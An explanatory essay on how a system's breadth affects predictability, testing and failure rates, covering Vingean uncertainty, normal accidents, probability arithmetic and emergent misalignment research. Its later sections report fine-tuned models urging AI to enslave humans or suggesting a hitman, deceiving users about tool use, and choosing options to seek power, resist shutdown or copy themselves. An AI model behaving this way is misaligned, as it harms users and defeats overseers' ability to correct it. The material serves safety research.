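Deep Blue's unpredictable moves are an example of a more general difficulty. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

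*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies this to AI. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, so a weaker player can't predict them all. But that player can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being less sure about an agent's actions and more sure about their outcome.

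Being unable to predict a skilled system's moves differs from ordinary ignorance, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you considered unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

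Vingean uncertainty can arise in a single domain. Arbital describes it as applying to an agent that is smarter than us "in a domain", and chess alone is enough to produce it. The effect disappears in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. It therefore depends on how capable the system is compared with the person making the prediction, and on whether the domain is complicated enough for that difference to affect what the system does.

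A system that works in more domains can surprise people in more places. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice facing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. He also suspects that richer domains make an agent harder to predict. But the richness of a domain is different from the number of domains, since driving through a city is richer than a dozen simple board games combined. Yudkowsky adds that a system less competent than a person may still act unpredictably if it searches among options that people rarely consider.

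Breadth could also add Vingean uncertainty even if the system gets no better at its best subject. A doctor can roughly anticipate what a competent medical program will advise, and a tax lawyer can do the same for a tax program. An assistant that matches both programs will know more about tax than the doctor and more about medicine than the lawyer, and any one supervisor will be a layperson in most of its domains. A company can hire a specialist for every domain it knows about, but if the assistant advises a patient to delay an operation until the next tax year, the doctor may not have thought about tax and the lawyer may not see the medical danger.

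Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues that if a person could predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

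Yampolskiy accepts that the result still allows predictions that are better than chance, and anyone can predict what a superhuman chess program will do when it has only one legal move. The proof also has a gap, because someone with a copy of a program can often find out what it will do in a given situation by running it there, without becoming any cleverer. The proof is more convincing as a limit on what people can work out in their heads.

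The number of domains plays almost no part in Yampolskiy's argument. He writes that the limit on prediction is "particularly pronounced" for advanced general systems in novel domains, but he gives no separate argument for this. He says people can already observe unpredictability in Deep Blue, AlphaZero and IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. His rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it, so it depends on the system's capability.

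A system can reliably produce a safe outcome through actions nobody predicted, so his further conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky likewise write that a system's specific behaviour may be unpredictable "even if the programmers do everything right".

If testers can learn what a system does by running it, the practical difficulty is choosing which situations to try. They can test any situation they think of, but an open-ended system will meet many they didn't think of. These are Bostrom and Yudkowsky's unforeseen contexts, the part of their argument most relevant to breadth.

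*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) makes an argument that does depend on the number of domains. It treats a general AI as a superset of all narrow ones, which would therefore have all their failures, plus new ones that arise when those failures combine. The point about combinations is plausible, as the advice about the operation suggests. The rest assumes that a general system does each job in the same way as the narrow system it replaces, but a general program that learned Go differently from KataGo could have different weaknesses, and more or fewer of them. The paper also predicts that failures will grow in proportion to AI's capability, which is a separate claim.

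### Complexity and accidents

Engineers who study accidents have a similar worry. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report* from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, people and procedures. The reliability of one component does not determine whether that arrangement is safe. Airlines use weather models that are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive new measurements and are trained to cope with sudden changes. A highly accurate face-recognition system, however, can help a malicious user persecute people.

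Dobbe argues that making a system more general pushes it into more complex domains, which have their own hazards. He also draws on the writing of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, about software. The strength of materials limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but almost nothing physical stops programmers from adding more functions, or patches when those functions go wrong. The limit is what people can understand, and Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case of this "curse of flexibility", and for many safety-critical uses he would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse.

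Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after Three Mile Island, gives a reason to expect accidents in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects others. In a system with both, small failures can combine in ways that baffle the operators and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called such accidents "normal", though they are rare, because they come from the system's structure.

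The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. When all four occurred together, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made things worse.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply normal accident theory to AI. They claim that making AI components more complex and broadening their role both make a system harder to comprehend, and so lead to more normal accidents. In one of their examples, the unexpected behavior came entirely from a more complex mechanism, because the component did the same single job as before. Engineers found that adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run a machine, could work well for a long time,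 suddenly start to oscillate and then settle down again. During the calm period, the incoming signal varied too little for the controller to estimate its settings properly, so they drifted until the controller became unstable. The oscillation then supplied enough variation to correct them. Simpler controllers had not behaved like this.

The main weakness in Dobbe's argument as a case against breadth is that the number of kinds of work a system does is separate from how complicated its mechanism is. A program that searches documents for a phrase is very simple, and it is equally useful to a lawyer and a chemist. If a company limited a large language model to answering questions about parking permits, the model's range of uses would shrink enormously, but the billions of numbers inside it would be as hard to understand as before.

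Perrow's classification supports this. In the chart reproduced in *Accidents, Normal*, a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, although it does one job, producing electricity. A university does many more kinds of work, and its parts also interact in complex ways, though the unexpected interactions are often welcome. It is also loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can teach the class or the students can take it later.

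But the chart also gives Dobbe some support, because it places government agencies with several goals among the complex systems and those with a single goal among the simpler, "linear" ones. In the theory, one mark of a complex system is that several parts share a component, so one fault can affect them all. A general-purpose model is such a component if a company uses it for customer service, accounts and hiring. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that treating a large model as a single part only seems to reduce interactions, because that one part contains a vast array of parts and human decisions.

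*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires identifying the interactions that matter. A list of the subjects a chatbot can discuss doesn't identify any. The theory applies more readily to an assistant that can read a company's email, change its records and make payments, because a mistake in one place can quickly have effects in another. Those effects depend on what the assistant can access and how much it does without approval. Automated share trading is also fast and tightly coupled, even though it is only one kind of work. Breadth may contribute by giving companies more reasons to connect an AI system to their other systems, and studying how companies behave could test this.

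The theory also explains fewer disasters than one might expect. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl disaster and the Bhopal chemical leak were not accidents of this type, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that famous disasters came from unforeseeable interactions. Some people working on the space shuttle knew about the faulty seals that destroyed Challenger, but the organisation did not act on this knowledge. If AI disasters are similar, many will involve behaviour that somebody foresaw.

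Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow was right about complexity and coupling but too pessimistic about what engineers can do. He assumed they would add backup devices, which make a system more complicated. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a design or separate its parts. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A broad AI system could similarly have separate parts that do different jobs and share little.

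Dulac and colleagues add that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship, just as emergency braking can protect a pedestrian nobody expected. This answers much of the worry about unforeseen contexts, but the shipbuilder still needs to know that the ship could sink. The list of such dangers is short for a sepsis alarm, but for a general assistant it has to include bad medical advice, leaked secrets, broken software, help for criminals and harms from whatever else people may use the assistant for next year. Breadth therefore makes the dangers harder to foresee, even if the mechanism stays the same.

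### Which claim the arguments support

These arguments give little reason to think that a broader system is more likely to fail in any given use. The chance of failure depends on how often people make unusual requests and how well the system handles them. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are for routine letters and summaries, the remaining requests could vary enormously and still add very little to that chance.

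These arguments provide somewhat more support for the claim that a broader system is more likely to fail in at least one domain, but a system can face an unforeseen situation without failing. Evolution had not prepared the astronauts who walked on the Moon for conditions there, and they came home safely. To conclude that harm is more likely, we would need to know how often a system handles unforeseen situations badly, and none of these arguments provides a figure.

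They best support the claim that the developers of a broader system are less able to predict where it will fail. Those developers have more kinds of harm to think of, and they are more likely to be judging work outside their own expertise. The support is strongest for systems with open-ended uses. When developers add a function to a bank's telephone menu, they know what new thing they have to test. It is also risky to blame breadth whenever a system proves hard to predict, because Deep Blue was hard to predict due to its high capability, and the adaptive controllers due to their complicated mechanism.

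## How does the chance of a failure grow with the number of domains?

Probability theory shows how the failure rates of separate domains combine. As domains are added, the chance of a failure in at least one of them changes quite differently from the chance of a failure per use. We can't work out how often a broad system will fail from probability theory or from the arguments that breadth makes a system's behavior harder to foresee.

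### Failure in at least one domain

Suppose a system works in n domains, and in each one it has a probability p of doing something unwanted at least once in a year. It then gets through the year without failing in a given domain with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the domains are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. We can then multiply these probabilities, and the system avoids failure in all n domains with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of failure somewhere is the remainder:

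1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for one domain, 9.6% for ten and 63.4% for 100. It passes 50% at the 69th domain. While this chance is small, it is close to n × p, so doubling the number of domains almost doubles it. Growth slows later because no probability can exceed 100%. To keep the chance at 1% for 100 domains, the developers would have to reduce p to about 0.01% in every domain.

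When the domains have different failure rates, which domains a system covers can matter more than how many. If nine domains have a failure rate of 0.1% each and a tenth has a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 10.8%, nearly all of it from the tenth.

The way we count domains doesn't change the total chance of failure, as long as we adjust p to match. We can treat driving as one domain with a 1% chance of failure or as ten smaller domains with a chance of about 0.1% each, and the total is 1% either way. If we split driving into ten domains but kept p at 1% for each, we would overstate the risk. The formula describes a system that takes on new work, and relabelling its existing work adds no risk.

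The formula also assumes that every new domain brings additional use. Suppose each use of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and people use it a million times a year. The same formula, with uses in place of domains, gives a 63.2% chance of at least one failure in a year. Adding domains doesn't change that figure if the total number of uses and the failure rate per use stay the same. Some of the growth that seems to come from breadth is therefore due to scale of use.

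### When domains share faults

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a general-purpose system, because the same model is used in every domain and a single flaw may affect many of them. Without independence, we can't calculate the chance of a failure in at least one domain from the separate probabilities alone, but we can still set limits on it. It can't be lower than the largest single probability, because a failure in that domain is enough. It can't be higher than the sum of all the probabilities, because the sum counts a year with failures in two domains twice.

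With a 1% chance of failure in each domain, the limits are as follows:

| Number of domains | All domains fail together | Failures are independent | No two domains fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

If the domains share all their flaws, so that they always fail together, adding 99 domains to the first doesn't raise the chance of a failure in at least one domain. If they share only some flaws, the chance falls between that case and the case where all flaws are independent. Suppose that half of each domain's 1% chance of failure comes from one flaw common to all 100 domains, and the rest comes from independent flaws. The chance of a failure in at least one domain is then about 40%.

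Shared faults make failures cluster across domains. If each of 100 domains has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the average is one domain failure a year whether or not the faults are shared. But if they are perfectly shared, all 100 domains fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other 99. Counting only the years with a failure therefore makes shared faults look better, because it ignores how many domains fail at once. Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that some faults do spread between domains, so the figure that assumes independent failures is probably wrong for current models.

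### Failure in a given use

The chance of failure per use is an average over the domains, weighted by how much people use each one. Take the translation program whose developers extended it to tax advice. If 90% of uses are translations, which go wrong 0.1% of the time, and 10% are tax questions, which go wrong 2% of the time, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

The overall rate has nearly tripled, although someone who only wants translations still faces a 0.1% chance of an error. If the tax advice went wrong only 0.05% of the time, the overall rate would fall to 0.095%. Assuming that the extra training leaves the old domains unchanged, a new domain changes the average failure rate by its share of use multiplied by the difference between its failure rate and the old average. It therefore raises the chance of failure per use only if its failure rate is higher than the old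 average.

The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose people ask for 900 translations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error is 59.4%. If they also ask 100 tax questions, each with a 0.05% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error rises to 61.3%, while the average chance of an error per use falls from 0.1% to 0.095%.

### Combinations of domains

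The failures discussed so far each involve one domain, but some arise only when a system combines two, as when an assistant recommends delaying an operation for tax reasons. The number of possible pairs is n(n − 1)/2, so ten domains make 45 pairs and 100 domains make 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If each pair had an independent 0.01% chance a year of producing a failure that neither domain would produce alone, the yearly chance of at least one such failure would be about 0.45% with ten domains and about 39% with 100.

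These figures are probably too high for real systems, because many pairs of domains rarely come up together. Few people, for example, need advice that combines chess with parking permits. But some failures could occur only when three or more domains are combined, and 100 domains have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of all sizes. Whether that matters depends on how many conditions usually have to coincide before a fault causes a failure.

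Software engineers have studied this question for ordinary programs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, then compared the results with earlier studies of other software.

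One of those studies covered recalls of medical devices. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws in the 109 recalls with enough detail to judge, and the most complex flaw caused a failure only when four conditions occurred together. In early releases of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. None of the failures that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed needed more than six conditions.

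This makes testing far more manageable. A device with 20 settings and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of any four settings. So few tests can be enough because each one fixes all 20 settings at once, and so tests one combination of values for each of the 4,845 groups of four settings.

The evidence is limited even for ordinary software. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary from the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, covers six studies and calls the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of them, the researchers planted the errors themselves. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, as they can in a long conversation or a task with many steps.

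Applying the result to domains is harder still, because the conditions in these studies were settings and inputs, and a single domain can contain hundreds of them. If the pattern held for domains, developers could concentrate on testing single domains and small groups of domains, but they would lose most of the saving in the number of tests. One test of the 20-setting device covers 190 pairs of settings, while a question about tax and surgery covers only one pair of domains.

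Learned systems are also harder to test because they have no written list of settings. Testers have to choose the factors themselves, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that they must divide any continuous factors into a finite set of values. Testers can do this for the brightness of a photograph, but there is no obvious list of factors for everything a person might type.

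Where testers can list the factors, results from small combinations seem to help predict results from larger ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested models on four image tasks and one language task. They altered the inputs in one or two ways at a time, for instance by blurring an image and changing its brightness, and measured how often the models still answered correctly. They then trained another model on these results to predict accuracy under three or four alterations at once. Its error in estimating average accuracy was below 7%.

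That is good evidence about average accuracy but weak evidence about rare failures, because an error of a few per cent would hide a failure rate of 0.1%. Arif and colleagues themselves point out that a lane-detection model may cope with fog and with motion blur separately, yet fail when both are present.

KataGo's weakness in Go doesn't fit the software pattern well. If each of the 361 points on the board is a factor, the large ring of stones that defeats KataGo involves far more than six. If the whole ring counts as one factor, a test for it is easy to write, but a tester would only think of that factor after somebody had discovered the weakness.

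### Dividing a test budget

When a system passes every test, developers can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. A system with a true failure rate of q passes N independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. A higher rate would make a perfect record even less likely, so developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N.

Three thousand tests without a failure in one domain therefore put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate there. If the developers divide the same tests equally among ten domains, each domain gets 300, and the limit for each is 1%. With 100 domains, each gets only 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%. Drug researchers lose precision in the same way when they look at patients by age or sex. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply the rule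 to subgroups, but that each subgroup has fewer patients than the whole trial.

Even the 1% limit is a little too low if the developers want to make a claim about all ten domains together. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with independent tests the probability that all ten are right could be as low as 60%. To be 95% confident in the whole set, the developers need 99.5% confidence in each limit, which raises each limit to about 1.8%. They could lower the limits by running more tests. Bringing every domain down to 0.1% takes 30,000 tests in total for 95% confidence in each limit separately, and about 53,000 for 95% confidence in all ten together.

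The broader system may be as reliable in every domain as the narrower one, but its developers learn less about each domain from the same amount of testing. They could learn more by pooling all 3,000 results, but they would have to assume that the failure rate is the same in every domain, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

### Testing on real use

A developer who only wants to limit the chance of failure per use doesn't need to divide the 3,000 tests among domains. If testers draw the cases at random from real use, each test has the same chance of failing as a randomly chosen use. If the system passes every test, they can limit their estimate of the overall failure rate to about 0.1%, whether the system covers one domain or 1,000. The limit is still weak for any rarely used domain. A domain that accounts for 1% of uses will appear in about 30 of the tests, so its own failure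 rate could still be close to 10%.

Developers can't sample the future use of a system they haven't released, but they can use the previous model's conversations as a substitute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about tool use, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

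The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked about as well overall. Simulation did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

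Changes in what people asked explain little of that error. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for sampling from recent use. However, the study covered successive models in the same product and excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. Requests could change much more when a company adds a new kind of work.

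A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had held with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 to predict how often newer models misbehave. By the 3/N rule, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of any misbehaviour with a rate of 0.003%. For three recent models, the predictions were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. But a sample can be big enough for the rule and still contain almost none of the relevant uses. The old conversations hardly covered tools and longer tasks, and in the six categories most connected with these, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others.

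The 3/N rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. Williams and colleagues write that sampling from real use turns the problem of coverage into problems of sample size and auditing, meaning the ability to find misbehaviour in the sample. Auditing may well be the harder problem for unforeseen behaviour, since a test that only looks for known faults can pass a reply containing a new one. Williams and colleagues therefore have an automated system look for new kinds of misbehaviour as well, and report that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Some faults may only become visible in real use, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of reliance on outdated information.

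### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A model that answers billions of requests can regularly fail in ways that never occurred in a few thousand tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures by estimating how likely each request in a test set was to produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it passed or failed. A language model's answers vary, so a request that normally passes may still produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand.

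The chance of at least one harmful answer to n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the probability of a harmful answer to one request. This is the formula for independent domains, applied to requests instead. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single request is likely to cause harm. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

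Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to cause a failure, and a larger set of requests will usually contain some that are even more likely to cause one. To forecast how much more likely, Jones and colleagues converted each request's probability of failure, p, to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For large n, the score that only one request in n exceeds rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to the much larger number of requests that a released model would receive.

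The researchers first tried this on requests for help making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers mostly measured the probability that Anthropic's Claude models would give one specific harmful answer to each request. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

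Forecasts of the total risk were rougher. With 1,000 test requests, they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of 20 is a large error, but a test set with no failures would otherwise give only the 3/N limit.

The second experiment is closer to the question of breadth. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. The prompts gave the model various personalities and jobs in domains such as sales, business and medicine. The researchers then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that option under any of the prompts.

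On individual questions, the forecasts were wrong by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simpler method by 0.12. On questions where no prompt in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, the forecasts' error rose to 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because testing has not revealed a problem. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

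Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts, not the number of domains, so their results can't show whether a broader system is riskier. They also drew the test prompts and the larger set from the same source, so they did not study distribution shift. They acknowledge that users may use a model in new settings as its abilities become known. A forecast based on sales and medical prompts might fail badly if companies started using the model to run warehouses, because the worst warehouse prompts might not lie on the same line.

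## Can a fault learned in one domain appear in others?

In 2025, researchers found that a language model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions about boredom, money and marriage. They named the effect emergent misalignment. In this research, a misaligned answer is one that is harmful or deceptive, or that otherwise conflicts with what people want from the system. The researchers had fine-tuned the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller and usually specialised set of examples. Companies often do this too, and a company that fine-tunes a general assistant on programming problems expects to change mainly how it programs.

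### Insecure code and its effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained only code and didn't mention the code's security flaw. As the researchers had expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in response to similar requests.

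The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and for coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some said that AI should enslave humans. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman.

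Similar misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models in much the same way on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. Since neither writing code nor the flawed code causes the misalignment by itself, they suspect that it depends on the intention the answers imply. A security hole looks malicious when someone slips it into another person's program, but not when they supply it for a lesson.

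They also compared the insecure-code models with others that they had trained to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones, so a developer who tested only for refusals could easily miss the change.

Other training data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers. They instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", asked it to continue number sequences, and used its answers as training data with the instruction removed. The answers often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other groups have produced the effect with bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports.

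Most of these datasets came at least partly from language models, so it is unclear whether ordinary human mistakes would have the same effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned. Training on the most upvoted answers also did, but to a lesser degree, so some of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything bad in the data.

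Stopping training after a model has learned the narrow task but before the fault spreads seems to help only a little. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of training schedules on risky financial advice and compared how the resulting runs behaved elsewhere. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest advantage of any run over another that had learned the advice no better was between two and five points out of 100. Diluting the bad data seems to work better. Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before broad misalignment appeared.

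### Why the choice of questions changes the rate

The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, so it doesn't mean that one in five answers to ordinary users would be harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues registered before the experiment.

Both figures can be right, because a misalignment rate is an average over questions and the effect varies widely from one question to another. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to two open-ended questions 40% of the time, and never does so on eight routine ones. Its rate is 8% if tested on all ten questions and 40% if tested on only the two open-ended ones. Neither figure measures the chance of failure each time someone uses the model.

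Zhang and colleagues report widely different scores across three sets of questions for a model trained on risky financial advice. On a scale where 100 is harmless, it averaged about 68 on everyday questions, 48 on 24 questions from Betley and colleagues, and 22 on questions from a benchmark of harmful behaviour. These scores were measured after fine-tuning, so some of the differences may have existed beforehand.

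Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when the format of a question or its answer resembled the training data. The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when a question required the answer in Python code, and some models that had given none on the original questions did so in this format. The number-trained model gave misaligned answers most often when the researchers put a question in the format of the number lists.

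Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained a model on bad answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested every model on all 12. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across topics, but much less evenly across tasks. A model that had learned to tutor badly in one topic also tutored badly in the others, but was less likely to write a bad summary.

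Some of this may simply reflect how much room a task leaves for harm. Advice about a risky investment could be both plausible and ruinous, whereas a summary of a mathematical passage is hard to make harmful without making it nonsense. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each request left for harm before looking at any answers. After training, requests with more room for harm received more misaligned answers.

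Developers may be able to partly predict where a learned fault will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly a model represented each of 822 test requests and the training examples before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, requests closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The original models showed almost no such pattern.

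Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so the relation for a single request is probably weaker. Zhang and colleagues worked with individual questions, and their measurements inside the models before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. Such measurements can help a developer decide which requests to check first, but only among the requests the developer has thought of.

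### Different faults behind the same rate

Two models with the same misalignment rate may have different faults. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery, invented facts and help with weapons of mass destruction. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it is not evidence that the fault has spread to other subjects.

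They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the score would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model behaves badly every time.

Averaged over the datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same requests, the scores stayed near zero, so the test questions alone were not causing the bad behaviour. But Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Qwen's low score may also be partly due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

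The team then compared these results with the older test of eight questions, which ranked the models in much the same order but was worse at showing what had gone wrong. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the old test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of behaviour. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on the old test even though discrimination had risen by 0.18, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

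The results have limitations. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs, and they used language models as judges.

### Two explanations

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why the fault spreads. One is the inference account. Language models learn from text by many kinds of writer, and representing what kind of writer produced a text helps them predict how it continues. Training on thousands of answers that only a reckless or malicious writer would give may shift this representation. If the model uses the same representation for every subject, its answers will then change on every subject.

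According to the accumulation account, a fault spreads to other domains as a by-product of optimisation. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make the bad answers more likely. Some of those numbers also affect answers about other things, so those answers change too. The model doesn't need to represent a writer for this to happen.

Betley and colleagues' teaching example favours the inference account, because the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it changed. If inference is right, the link between domains should exist before fine-tuning. Bad data from several domains should also do more damage than the same amount from one, because ignorance of one subject can't explain why a writer is wrong about medicine, money, sport and code. If accumulation is right, spreading the data across domains should weaken its effect.

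Nadaf tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. To look for a link that existed before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from it. Nadaf did this in four domains and compared the patterns. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), they overlapped by 0.51 on average, about 657 times as much as random patterns would.

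Differences in writing style also produced overlapping patterns, with an even higher overlap of 0.80. But the pattern for recklessness lay mostly outside the one for style, so style doesn't explain it.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the shared pattern from its internal activity. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

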